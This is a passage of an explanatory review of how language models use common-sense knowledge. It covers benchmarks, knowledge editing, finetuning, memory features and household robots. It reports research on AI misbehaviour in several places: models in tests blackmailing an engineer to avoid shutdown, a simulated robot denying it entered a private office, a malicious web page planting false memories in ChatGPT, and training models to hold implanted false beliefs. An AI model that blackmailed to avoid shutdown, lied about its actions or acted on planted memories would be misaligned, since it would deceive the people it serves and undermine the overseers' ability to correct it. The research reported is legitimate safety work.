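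S = p(active) − p(removed)

Here p(active) is the share of answers that choose the action the constraint requires, in this case driving, when the constraint applies. p(removed) is the share that choose the same action when the constraint doesn't apply. S is 1 for a model that always chooses driving to have the car washed and walking to buy the card, and 0 for one that chooses driving equally often in both cases.

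Suppose a model answers each version seven times. It outputs "drive" all seven times for the wash and five times for the gift card. It would score 100 per cent on an ordinary test, which uses only the wash version. Its selectivity is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29, and its average accuracy over the two versions is 64 per cent.

#### Distance sweeps

Li and colleagues also varied the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for seven open-weight models. They read off the probabilities of the two answers directly and computed

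s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model applied the constraint strictly, s would stay below zero at every distance for the car wash, because walking is never right. None of the seven did this. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, and the car wash curve was just lower:

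s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number for each model. For Qwen3-32B it averaged −2.9. At 10 metres this model scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which still makes "walk" about 130 times as probable as "drive". It first preferred driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres.

Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, consistently chose driving for the car wash, because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee. At 10 metres it scored 0.9 for coffee, so a small shift was enough to lower its score to −2.1 for the car wash. Its curve had the same shape as the other models' curves.

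The shift is hard to interpret. A question about washing a car mentions a car, and one about coffee doesn't, so the word alone may make "drive" more probable. When the researchers kept the car wash as the destination but changed the errand to buying a coffee, the scores moved much less than when they changed the distance, and not always in the expected direction. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The sweeps show that distance strongly affected these models' scores, but not that every model represented the requirement.

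#### CORE-100

CORE-100, the main experiment in *The Model Says Walk*, controls for wording much more tightly. It has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit, often a single word. In a scenario about moving a couch, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry. Five people rated every version, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the right action and the edit reversed that action.

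Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table also shows their results on the 16 scenarios most like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues computed S before rounding.

| | p(active) | p(removed) | S | p(active), object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
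| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

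All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint but acted on a nonexistent one 18 per cent of the time, which puts it fourth. GPT-5.4 acted on nonexistent constraints 31 per cent of the time. An ordinary test would not have detected these errors.

The two kinds of error aren't equally serious, though selectivity counts them equally. Somebody who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while somebody who walks to the car wash has to go home again for the car. In other errands an imagined requirement can be expensive, for example if an assistant sends people to a notary with copies that don't need to be certified.

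Missed constraints were concentrated in errands where the person has to bring an object. The average model chose the right action in 73 per cent of its answers to these, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of constraint. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, only 46 per cent of the average model's answers were "drive". GPT-OSS-120B had passed the car wash question in the sweeps but got fewer than half of the bring-an-object errands right, so a single famous question is a poor guide to how a model handles similar ones.

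Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. The experiment leaves out today's leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Two of the ten models got every answer right when an object had to be brought along, and newer models may also do better when that constraint is absent. Some of this success could come from training, because the car wash question is famous and later models may have seen it. A model that had only memorised "drive" would still lose points on the versions with the constraint removed.

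Graders can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers to questions from which a constraint had been removed, but its instructions still described that constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

### One sentence about the constraint

For each active question, Li and colleagues wrote one version that states the constraint, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and another that adds an irrelevant remark of the same length, about the couch's light grey cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of stating the constraint from the effect of making the question longer.

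Compared with the irrelevant remark, the sentence raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, the three models that had missed the most constraints. The other seven gained at most 7 points, since most of them had little room to improve. With the sentence, every model chose the right action at least 95 per cent of the time.

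This is about as clear a success as plain words have had in any experiment. But stating the constraint helps only a user who already suspects that the model will miss it, and that user has little need for the model's advice about the couch. It would help a developer more, who could write such sentences once for many users. The experiment doesn't show whether a stated constraint would also affect errands where it is irrelevant. For example, a standing note that cars must be at the car wash to be washed might lead the model to tell even more people to drive there when they only want to buy a gift card.

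The choice of sentence matters too. In one of Jo's conditions, the prompt placed the user at home and her 2022 Honda Civic in the driveway. The model had all the facts but recommended driving only 30 per cent of the time. The couch sentence states the requirement, whereas the model has to work out from the Civic's location that the car must move. Notes for an assistant should therefore spell out what a task requires as well as describe the situation.

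### Prompts that add no facts

If a model has the fact and fails to use it, an instruction to think more carefully should help. Jo's best-known result supports this. When a prompt that didn't mention cars told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, the share of right answers rose from zero to 85 per cent. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Adding the note about the Civic raised the score to 95 per cent.

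Li and colleagues found almost no such benefit. They tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and the gain was 0.04. Half of the estimates were negative. They also tried telling the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints in another 31 per cent of its answers, and its answers barely changed when the constraint was real.

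Part of the disagreement comes from the models' different starting points. Three of the four models already chose the right action in over 90 per cent of active cases, so they had little room to improve, while Jo's model started from zero. Jo also asked only one question, always with the constraint in force, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well. On an earlier, looser set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions seemed to help GPT-5.4, raising its score by nine points. On the matched pairs of CORE-100, the same instruction slightly reduced its selectivity.

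Jo's follow-up shows that the effect is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the short prompt now gave the right answer in all 100 trials. Jo then used the interview program's full prompt, which contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model got none of 20 trials right with one user profile and six with another.

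Some of the other instructions told the model to lead with specifics, so it often answered before reasoning. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. A language model can contradict its first line later in a response, but it can't take that line back. The model produced the relevant fact in the same response as the wrong advice.

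### SaliTrap

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, each with numbers that suggest a calculation. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take. In others, somebody wants to navigate by compass in a very strong magnetic field, pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens, or study the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam that is already over.

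A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and eight models passed less than 30 per cent. Models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they worded 19 scenarios in three ways. Accuracy rose from 70 to 84 per cent as the misleading detail became weaker, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

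In many failures the model noticed the problem early and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this for 44 per cent of all requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again in other ways. One version left out the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was physically realistic, such as whether an open funnel can carry sand. The models answered this version acceptably in 90 to 97 per cent of cases.

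Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the task suppresses it. This is surely right for the cases they re-asked, but it was almost certain from the start, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The researchers didn't re-ask the informative cases, in which a model did the whole calculation without objecting. They also asked only about impossible claims, so a model that calls everything impossible would have passed.

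The same weakness affects their remedy. Telling the models to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job raised the pass rate from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But SaliTrap has no matching requests that can succeed, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, so we can't tell how many sensible requests the instruction would have led the models to reject. The results from CORE-100 suggest the number could be large.

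The low scores come from questions selected to be difficult. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests until at least one of four strong models failed on them, and kept only the requests that met this test. As the researchers point out, the rate of 54.8 per cent on these questions doesn't measure how often a model fails in daily use. The marking is also strict. A model can fail if it explains that supermarkets don't take amusement park tokens but then works out the bill anyway, although many users would be content with that answer.

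### Humanity's First Exam

More recent models still make a few mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

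The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a family of question variants counted only if the model got every variant right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4 per cent. The same five models scored 100 per cent when succeeding at least once in four tries was enough. So they could answer these questions but sometimes didn't, as we would expect if models have the knowledge but use it unreliably.

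The exam is weak evidence about common sense in particular, though. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs in a picture may still have the relevant knowledge about steam. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Only 16 of the 544 questions test commonsense and physical reasoning, and the researchers chose the original questions partly because at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got them wrong.

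### Missing, unused or outweighed

A model that lacked the relevant facts would answer both versions of a CORE-100 question alike, so its selectivity would be close to zero. Even for errands in which an object has to come along, the ten models together reached a selectivity of 0.54. Across all scenarios and models, the edit moved an answer in the wrong direction only once. So in most cases, changing "couch" to "lamp" was enough to change the advice. This is better evidence that the knowledge is present than anything in the re-asking experiments, because the models received no hint or follow-up question.

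In the failures that remain, the knowledge seems to influence the answer but is outweighed by a stronger consideration, such as a short distance, so "unused" is not quite the right word. That would explain why models do better when the misleading detail is weaker, and why a sentence that states the constraint helps so much. Models that treated column names as a prior behaved similarly, since enough contrary examples could outweigh the names. A requirement should not be outweighed in this way, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, however short the distance is.

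The view that common sense is missing from models still has some support. Models that recommend driving to a car wash to buy gift cards have learned that cars and car washes go together, but haven't reliably learned when this matters. This could be called a gap in knowledge, although no single fact would fill it. McCarthy's definition of common sense also supports this view, because a model that knows where the car must be and still recommends walking has failed to draw an immediate consequence of what it knows. The results above are consistent with Davis and Marcus's view that models lack explicit reasoning about objects in space.

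Someone who has noticed the problem would tell the model the same fact whether it was missing or unused, so the distinction makes little practical difference to them. It matters more to a developer, who has to decide whether to add facts to the training data or train the model to check its advice against the user's goal.

An experiment could separate the two readings better than any so far. In the case of the driver who needs new tyres, the researcher would ask the model in separate conversations whether a car must be at the shop for the mechanics to fit tyres, and whether it must be there for its owner to pay a bill. A model that answers yes to both doesn't understand the requirement. If it answers both correctly but still tells the driver to walk, it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. The researcher would also have to include the cases in which the model never mentioned the problem,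 and repeat each question several times, since a single right answer may be luck.

Another test could use an invented fact. A prompt could explain that a made-up device recharges only inside a certain arch, then ask whether its owner should walk to the arch or ride the device there. The model could not have seen this fact in training but would have it in context, so a wrong answer could only mean that the model had failed to use it. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 often broke rules that it could list, which hints that models might fail this test too.

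Li and colleagues also suggest looking inside the models. With matched pairs, a researcher can record the numbers a network computes for "couch" and insert them while the network processes "lamp". If the advice changes, those numbers encode the information that the object is too heavy to carry. The researcher could then look for the same information in cases where the model gave the wrong advice. If it is there, the model represented the constraint, but something later in the computation outweighed it.

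## Does told knowledge last once the conversation ends?

What a user tells a model can change its advice only while that information is in the context. Suppose a bakery owner tells an assistant that the shop doesn't deliver on public holidays, then starts a new conversation the next morning. The new context doesn't contain that information, so the owner has to type it again.

### Three places to keep a statement

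The shopkeeper can avoid retyping the sentence by having it added to the start of every context, as software developers do with files of advice for programming agents. Another option is to store notes outside the model and have a program search them for each request, as MemPrompt and TeachMe did with users' corrections. A third is to finetune the model on the sentence, which changes its weights.

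| Where the statement is | Cost | Who can read it | How to correct or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model processes it again for every request | Anyone who can see the context | Edit or delete the sentence |
| Store of notes | A search for every request, which may miss the note | Anyone with access to the store | Edit or delete the note and any summaries made from it |
| Weights | Training beforehand, then almost nothing per answer | Nobody, at least not directly | Train again, or go back to an earlier version of the model |

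A stored note affects an answer only after the program copies it into the context, so a store has all the weaknesses of the context as well as its own. Searching the store also slows down each answer, as Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of these methods, *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*. Finetuning doesn't slow answers down, but developers have to repeat it whenever the knowledge changes, and it can make a model lose things it knew before (catastrophic forgetting).

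One compromise is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. They can remove the whole adapter later, but they can't delete a single sentence from it.

### The same facts in context and in weights

A model can also do less with a fact learned through finetuning than with the same fact given in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts both ways. Because the facts were invented, the model couldn't have known them already.

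One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For the celebrities tested, the name always came before the description in training. The model then had to match a description to the right name from four options. With the whole dataset in its context, it was almost always right. After finetuning on the same sentences, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Other celebrities in the dataset had appeared in both orders, and the finetuned model picked names that it had seen at the end of a sentence.

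Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. A likely cause is that training works in one direction, from earlier words to later ones. Finetuning on the sentence about Barrington raises

p(description | name)

but the question depends on

p(name | description)

and nothing in the training procedure raises that. When the sentence is in the context, attention can find the description and pick up the name beside it, whichever comes first.

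In a second reversal test, the model learned 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. It again did better when the comparisons were in its context than when it had been trained on them, but the gap was smaller.

The syllogism test asked the model to combine two statements. In one of its 69 examples, the statements are "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model then had to pick the true relationship between yomp and troff from six options, and the correct answer is "All troff are yomp". The finetuned model did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms can be solved by assuming that if A goes with B and B goes with C, then A probably goes with C. That shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all". The model did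 much better when the statements were in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. On this dataset, finetuning alone produced some correct reversals. If the articles say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to connect eagles with birds. Putting the articles in the model's context still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the articles said only which larger category a category belonged to.

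To fix this, they had the model work out consequences of the facts while the facts were in its context, then added these to the training data. Given "trillips are taller than zax", for example, the model would write "zax are shorter than trillips". In another version, it had the whole dataset in context and drew inferences that linked one document to the rest. Finetuning on the original facts plus these inferences worked about as well as putting the facts in context on the celebrity tests, and better on many of the animal and object tests.

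Anyone finetuning a model on the bakery's rule should therefore also train it on statements that bread for 1 May has to arrive on 30 April and that a missing delivery may mean the day is a holiday.

The experiments used only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version, both from 2024. On some tests the smaller version did worse with the facts in context than after finetuning. The full model also did much worse with facts in context when the celebrities had nonsense names. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context because more text interfered with performance.

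### Changing one fact

Updating a fact is harder than adding one, because some other facts have to change with it and most must stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the example of changing the American president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady has to change too, but the capital, currency and language should not.

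Knowledge editing tries to make such a change directly in the weights, without further training on text. Many methods treat part of a layer as a table of weights W that turns a vector k, which stands for the subject, into a vector v, which carries facts about it. The editor looks for a small change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)k = v*

where v* carries the new fact. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, adds the condition that ΔW should have no effect on the vectors of other subjects.

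RippleEdits, a set of tests that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, checks what else changes after someone edits one fact in a model. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should then give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

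*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and reports results for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known people and things. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for the subject | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| A fact about the new sibling | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| The edited fact, with the subject described indirectly (the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
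| A logical consequence (the new sibling's sibling is Prince) | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| An unrelated fact about the same subject | 22 | 60 | 50 |

The newer methods reliably changed the fact, but none of the three got the indirect description right, plausibly because the edit affects only what one part of the network does with Prince's vector. To answer the question about Paisley Park, the model must first identify the founder as Prince, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layer. The low scores for unrelated facts are arguably worse, because a user who changes one fact has no reason to check the others.

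Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the changed fact in the context instead of editing any weights. If the shopkeeper switches to another bakery, the delivery days, prices and phone number all change too, so a sentence in the context is much safer than an edit.

### Training on written documents

Companies usually have manuals and reports rather than single facts, and training a model on these documents often puts little of their knowledge into its weights. *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news from after the models' original training. A small Llama model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 30.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the news before any further training, and 29.6 per cent after training on the documents. Training on questions with answers instead raised the score to 34.0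 per cent, and training on both raised it to 35.8 per cent.

Their own method reached 54.9 per cent. The model answers each training question with and without the relevant passage. Training then makes the passage and the informed answer more probable and the uninformed answer less probable. The improvement is large, but the news totalled only about 51,500 tokens, which would fit in the context of many current models.

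Training on answers can also damage understanding. After training on questions and answers, the Llama model gave both the right answer and a good explanation, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, on 26.5 per cent of questions from American bar exams, down from 38.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so most of the loss was in the explanations, though there were only 117 test questions.

Documents work much better when there are thousands of them about the same fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the mixture. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Because the claims were false, a model that repeated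 one must have learned it from the documents.

The researchers then tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which depends on how hot they run. The finetuned model usually applied the claim in these tasks, while AlphaEdit did poorly. A model with a persuasive account of the claim in its context, the best of 20 written by another model, also usually applied it.

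The model with the claim in its context often gave it up during a debate with another model, but the finetuned model usually kept it, even when told that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claims that contradict basic science were the exception. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

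Knowledge this hard to override is useful only if the documents are right. If a company trained a wrong delivery rule into a model this way, it couldn't rely on a sentence in the context to correct the rule. The shopkeeper's facts may also be particularly easy to implant, since local delivery days don't contradict anything the model has read. In the experiments, plausible claims about recent events were the hardest to distinguish from genuine knowledge inside the network.

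Training a model on each new fact is slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to turn a document into an adapter in one step. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy on facts that contradict earlier training fell from 68 to 16 per cent as the model's original belief grew stronger.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact put in a marked place in its context. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each fact placed before its document. When given new facts, the model used them as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers to simple questions before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

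The figure of 9 per cent makes ordinary context look worse than it is. An answer counted only if it didn't mention where the fact came from, and the untrained model's answers nearly always did when they accepted a fact. Sutradhar and Roger want models that treat a false fact as real so that researchers can run realistic safety tests. The shopkeeper would want the source mentioned, because an answer that includes "according to your note from June" is easier to check.

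Their model was still easier to talk out of a fact than a model trained on thousands of documents about that fact. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single false fact had lost.

### Written principles

Developers also want to pass on advice about how to behave, which has to apply in situations nobody has described. Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude that explains how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training on such material. They measured misbehaviour with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

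Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. Finetuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

Another dataset did as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In its conversations the user, not the AI, faces an ethical problem, and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

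Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, the documents and stories together lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement survived later training with rewards. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than conversations with the same information did.

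This is good evidence that written principles can carry over to new situations, at least on Anthropic's own tests of fairly small and now older models, but it doesn't happen by default. Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the earlier results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas close to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

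OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* covers training a model on documents during midtraining, the stage between its main training and its finetuning. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after OpenAI trained the model to reason. In realistic chats and agent tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

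The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation that could fit both results. Two models with identical finetuning ended up with different values, depending on which principles were described in the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples. If so, they would have little effect when the later training is unrelated to them.

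### What assistants remember

Most users can't train a model, so they rely on an assistant's memory feature to keep what they tell it. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to draw on past conversations. Anthropic and Google added similar features. A program saves facts or summaries from conversations and puts some of them into the context of later ones, without changing the model's weights.

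Research systems vary in what they save. According to Gao and colleagues, Mem0 extracts important facts from conversations and merges them, while Zep tracks when each fact was true, which would help if a bakery changed its delivery days. MemGPT moves information between the context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests such memories with 500 questions about long chat histories. Some questions require information from several conversations or depend on when something happened. Others concern a fact the user later changed, or one the user never mentioned, in which case the assistant should say it doesn't know. Commercial assistants and models with long contexts were about 30 per cent less accurate when they had to remember information across many conversations. In a small trial,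 ChatGPT answered about 58 per cent of questions correctly from its memory, compared with about 92 per cent when the same model read the conversations in its context.

In that trial, ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as conversations accumulated. Both the models and the memory features have changed a lot since 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about today's products. But any program that saves a summary can lose important details, because it has to select what to keep before it receives the user's later questions.

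Summaries can also overgeneralize. Gao and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want reminders about work in the evening. If this is carelessly summarized as a dislike of talking about work, the assistant might not mention an urgent problem at noon. Deleting the original conversation wouldn't correct the error if the summary stayed in memory.

A memory also prolongs the effect of planted text. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious document or web page could make ChatGPT save false memories, which affected later conversations. A shopkeeper who relies on an assistant's memory should occasionally read through the saved notes.

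### Records with conditions and sources

Gao and colleagues argue that knowledge should not depend on any one model or product. Companies replace their AI agents every few months, and what an agent has learned usually stays in its weights, its context or a private memory. They propose an explicit layer of knowledge outside all agents, made up of records of the form

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

Here c is the content, f is its form (such as a sentence, a table or a program), C is the set of conditions under which it holds, π is its source, and ρ is its status, including how well someone has checked it. For the bakery, c would be "no deliveries on public holidays", f would be an English sentence, and π would be the bakery's email. C might be "at one branch, from June onwards", and ρ might be "confirmed by the shopkeeper".

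A program would store these records, merge them, look for general rules and draw conclusions. It would have to count ten copies of one report as one source and keep the known exceptions to each general rule. If the bakery withdrew its email, the program would flag every conclusion that depended on it, which can't be done when the knowledge is stored in a model's weights.

The proposal resembles Cyc, which also attached contexts to its entries, and Gao and colleagues expect the objection that this approach has failed before. They reply that programs can now collect knowledge automatically, and cite a network of 5.9 billion links built from over 50 million documents. This answers concerns about the work of collecting facts, but it is less convincing for conditions and sources. The whole proposal depends on these, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such programs rarely record them.

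Keeping processed records may also be unnecessary, because a capable agent could search the shop's old emails and sales figures whenever a question comes up and work out the delivery rule again. Gao and colleagues accept that this can work well for a single task, but object that every agent would repeat the work and then throw away the result. They propose comparing an agent that has the processed records with one that has only the raw material, using the same model and budget. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* doesn't report such a test, and Gao and colleagues concede that the records may not make individual answers more accurate. They expect the benefit to come from reusing the records, from corrections that reach everything they affect, and from being able to switch models more easily.

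Even a good record helps only if the system uses it. A language model receives the record in its context and may overlook or misapply it. Gao and colleagues add that forecasting models for numerical data usually can't take in a statement such as "demand drops on public holidays". JD.com's forecaster can, but only with a language model's help.

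## Common sense in home assistants and household robots

Nobody has written down most of what a family knows about its home. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, a robot that makes dinner has to know what "spicy" means to the people it is cooking for and whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf. It also has to know that Hector will be extra hungry after his workout, and that Aunt Barbara is coming, so the meal can't contain gluten or dairy.

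People who ask for dinner don't mention their household's facts and norms, because everyone in the house knows them. These differ from house to house. Some families leave pans to soak overnight, and others would be embarrassed if a visitor saw one soaking. In *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, Stankovic (2026) calls common sense highly personal and notes that people agree much less about social norms than about technology.

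Mistakes are also more serious in a home. Someone who walks to a car wash on bad advice can go back for the car, but a robot that drops a wedding present can't undo the damage.

### Russell's cat

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot that is looking after hungry children when it finds the fridge empty and notices the family cat. In a talk covered in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, he said the trouble starts if the robot doesn't understand "the balance between nutritional value and sentimental value".

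The robot could go wrong for two reasons, which a small calculation separates. Suppose it scores each possible dinner as

score = nutrition − w × loss to the family

where w is how much it cares about the family's loss. The cat has a nutrition of 8 and its loss would be 1,000. A delivered pizza has a nutrition of 5 and no loss.

A robot with w = 1 that mistakes the cat for livestock sets the loss at zero and prefers the cat by 8 to 5. It is missing a fact, so somebody can fix the mistake by saying "That's Milo, and the children love him", which lowers the cat's score to −992. A robot with w = 0 still gives the cat a score of 8 after accepting the same sentence. No fact about Milo will change its plan, because it is missing a value and gives the loss no weight.

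Russell proposes that robots should be uncertain about what people value and learn it from them. If the robot thinks there is a chance p that the family would suffer the loss, cooking the cat scores 8 − 1,000p, which is worse than pizza once p exceeds 0.003. A robot with even slight doubts would therefore order the pizza or ask. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes laboratories where robots watched imperfect demonstrations and learned preferences that people had never put into words.

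A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need values to do its job. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, it will smear a kitten's mess all over the living room, because it only follows a procedure that its designers expect to work most of the time.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about children and pets, and they usually show the relevant values in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the scenarios were described in writing, but when the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

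The researchers attribute much of the difference to models failing to understand their surroundings. This is a third way the robot could harm the cat, because it may know that nobody eats pets and care about the family but not recognise what it has picked up. Poor perception can't explain everything, though. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in an ordinary home.

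### "Tidy the kitchen before the guests come"

Suppose someone says this to a household robot and leaves the room. The table lists some of the things the robot needs to know, grouped by where it could learn them.

| | The model's training | The household | Looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as tidy | Clear surfaces, dishes put away, rubbish in the bin | The children's drawings stay on the table | What is on the surfaces now |
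| Dishes | A dishwasher can ruin crystal and wood | The blue mug is Grandpa's, and only he washes it | Whether the dishwasher is full |
| Cupboards | Plates usually go near other plates | The left door sticks, and the handle comes off if you pull hard | Whether there is room on the shelf |
| Food | Leftovers belong in the fridge | The pot on the stove is tonight's soup | Whether the stove is on |
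| Time | The work should be finished when guests arrive | They are coming at seven | How much there is left to do |

The information specific to a household would fit on a page, and most of it is exceptions to the model's default assumptions. Without that page, a robot would do a reasonable job but might pour away soup that someone meant to keep.

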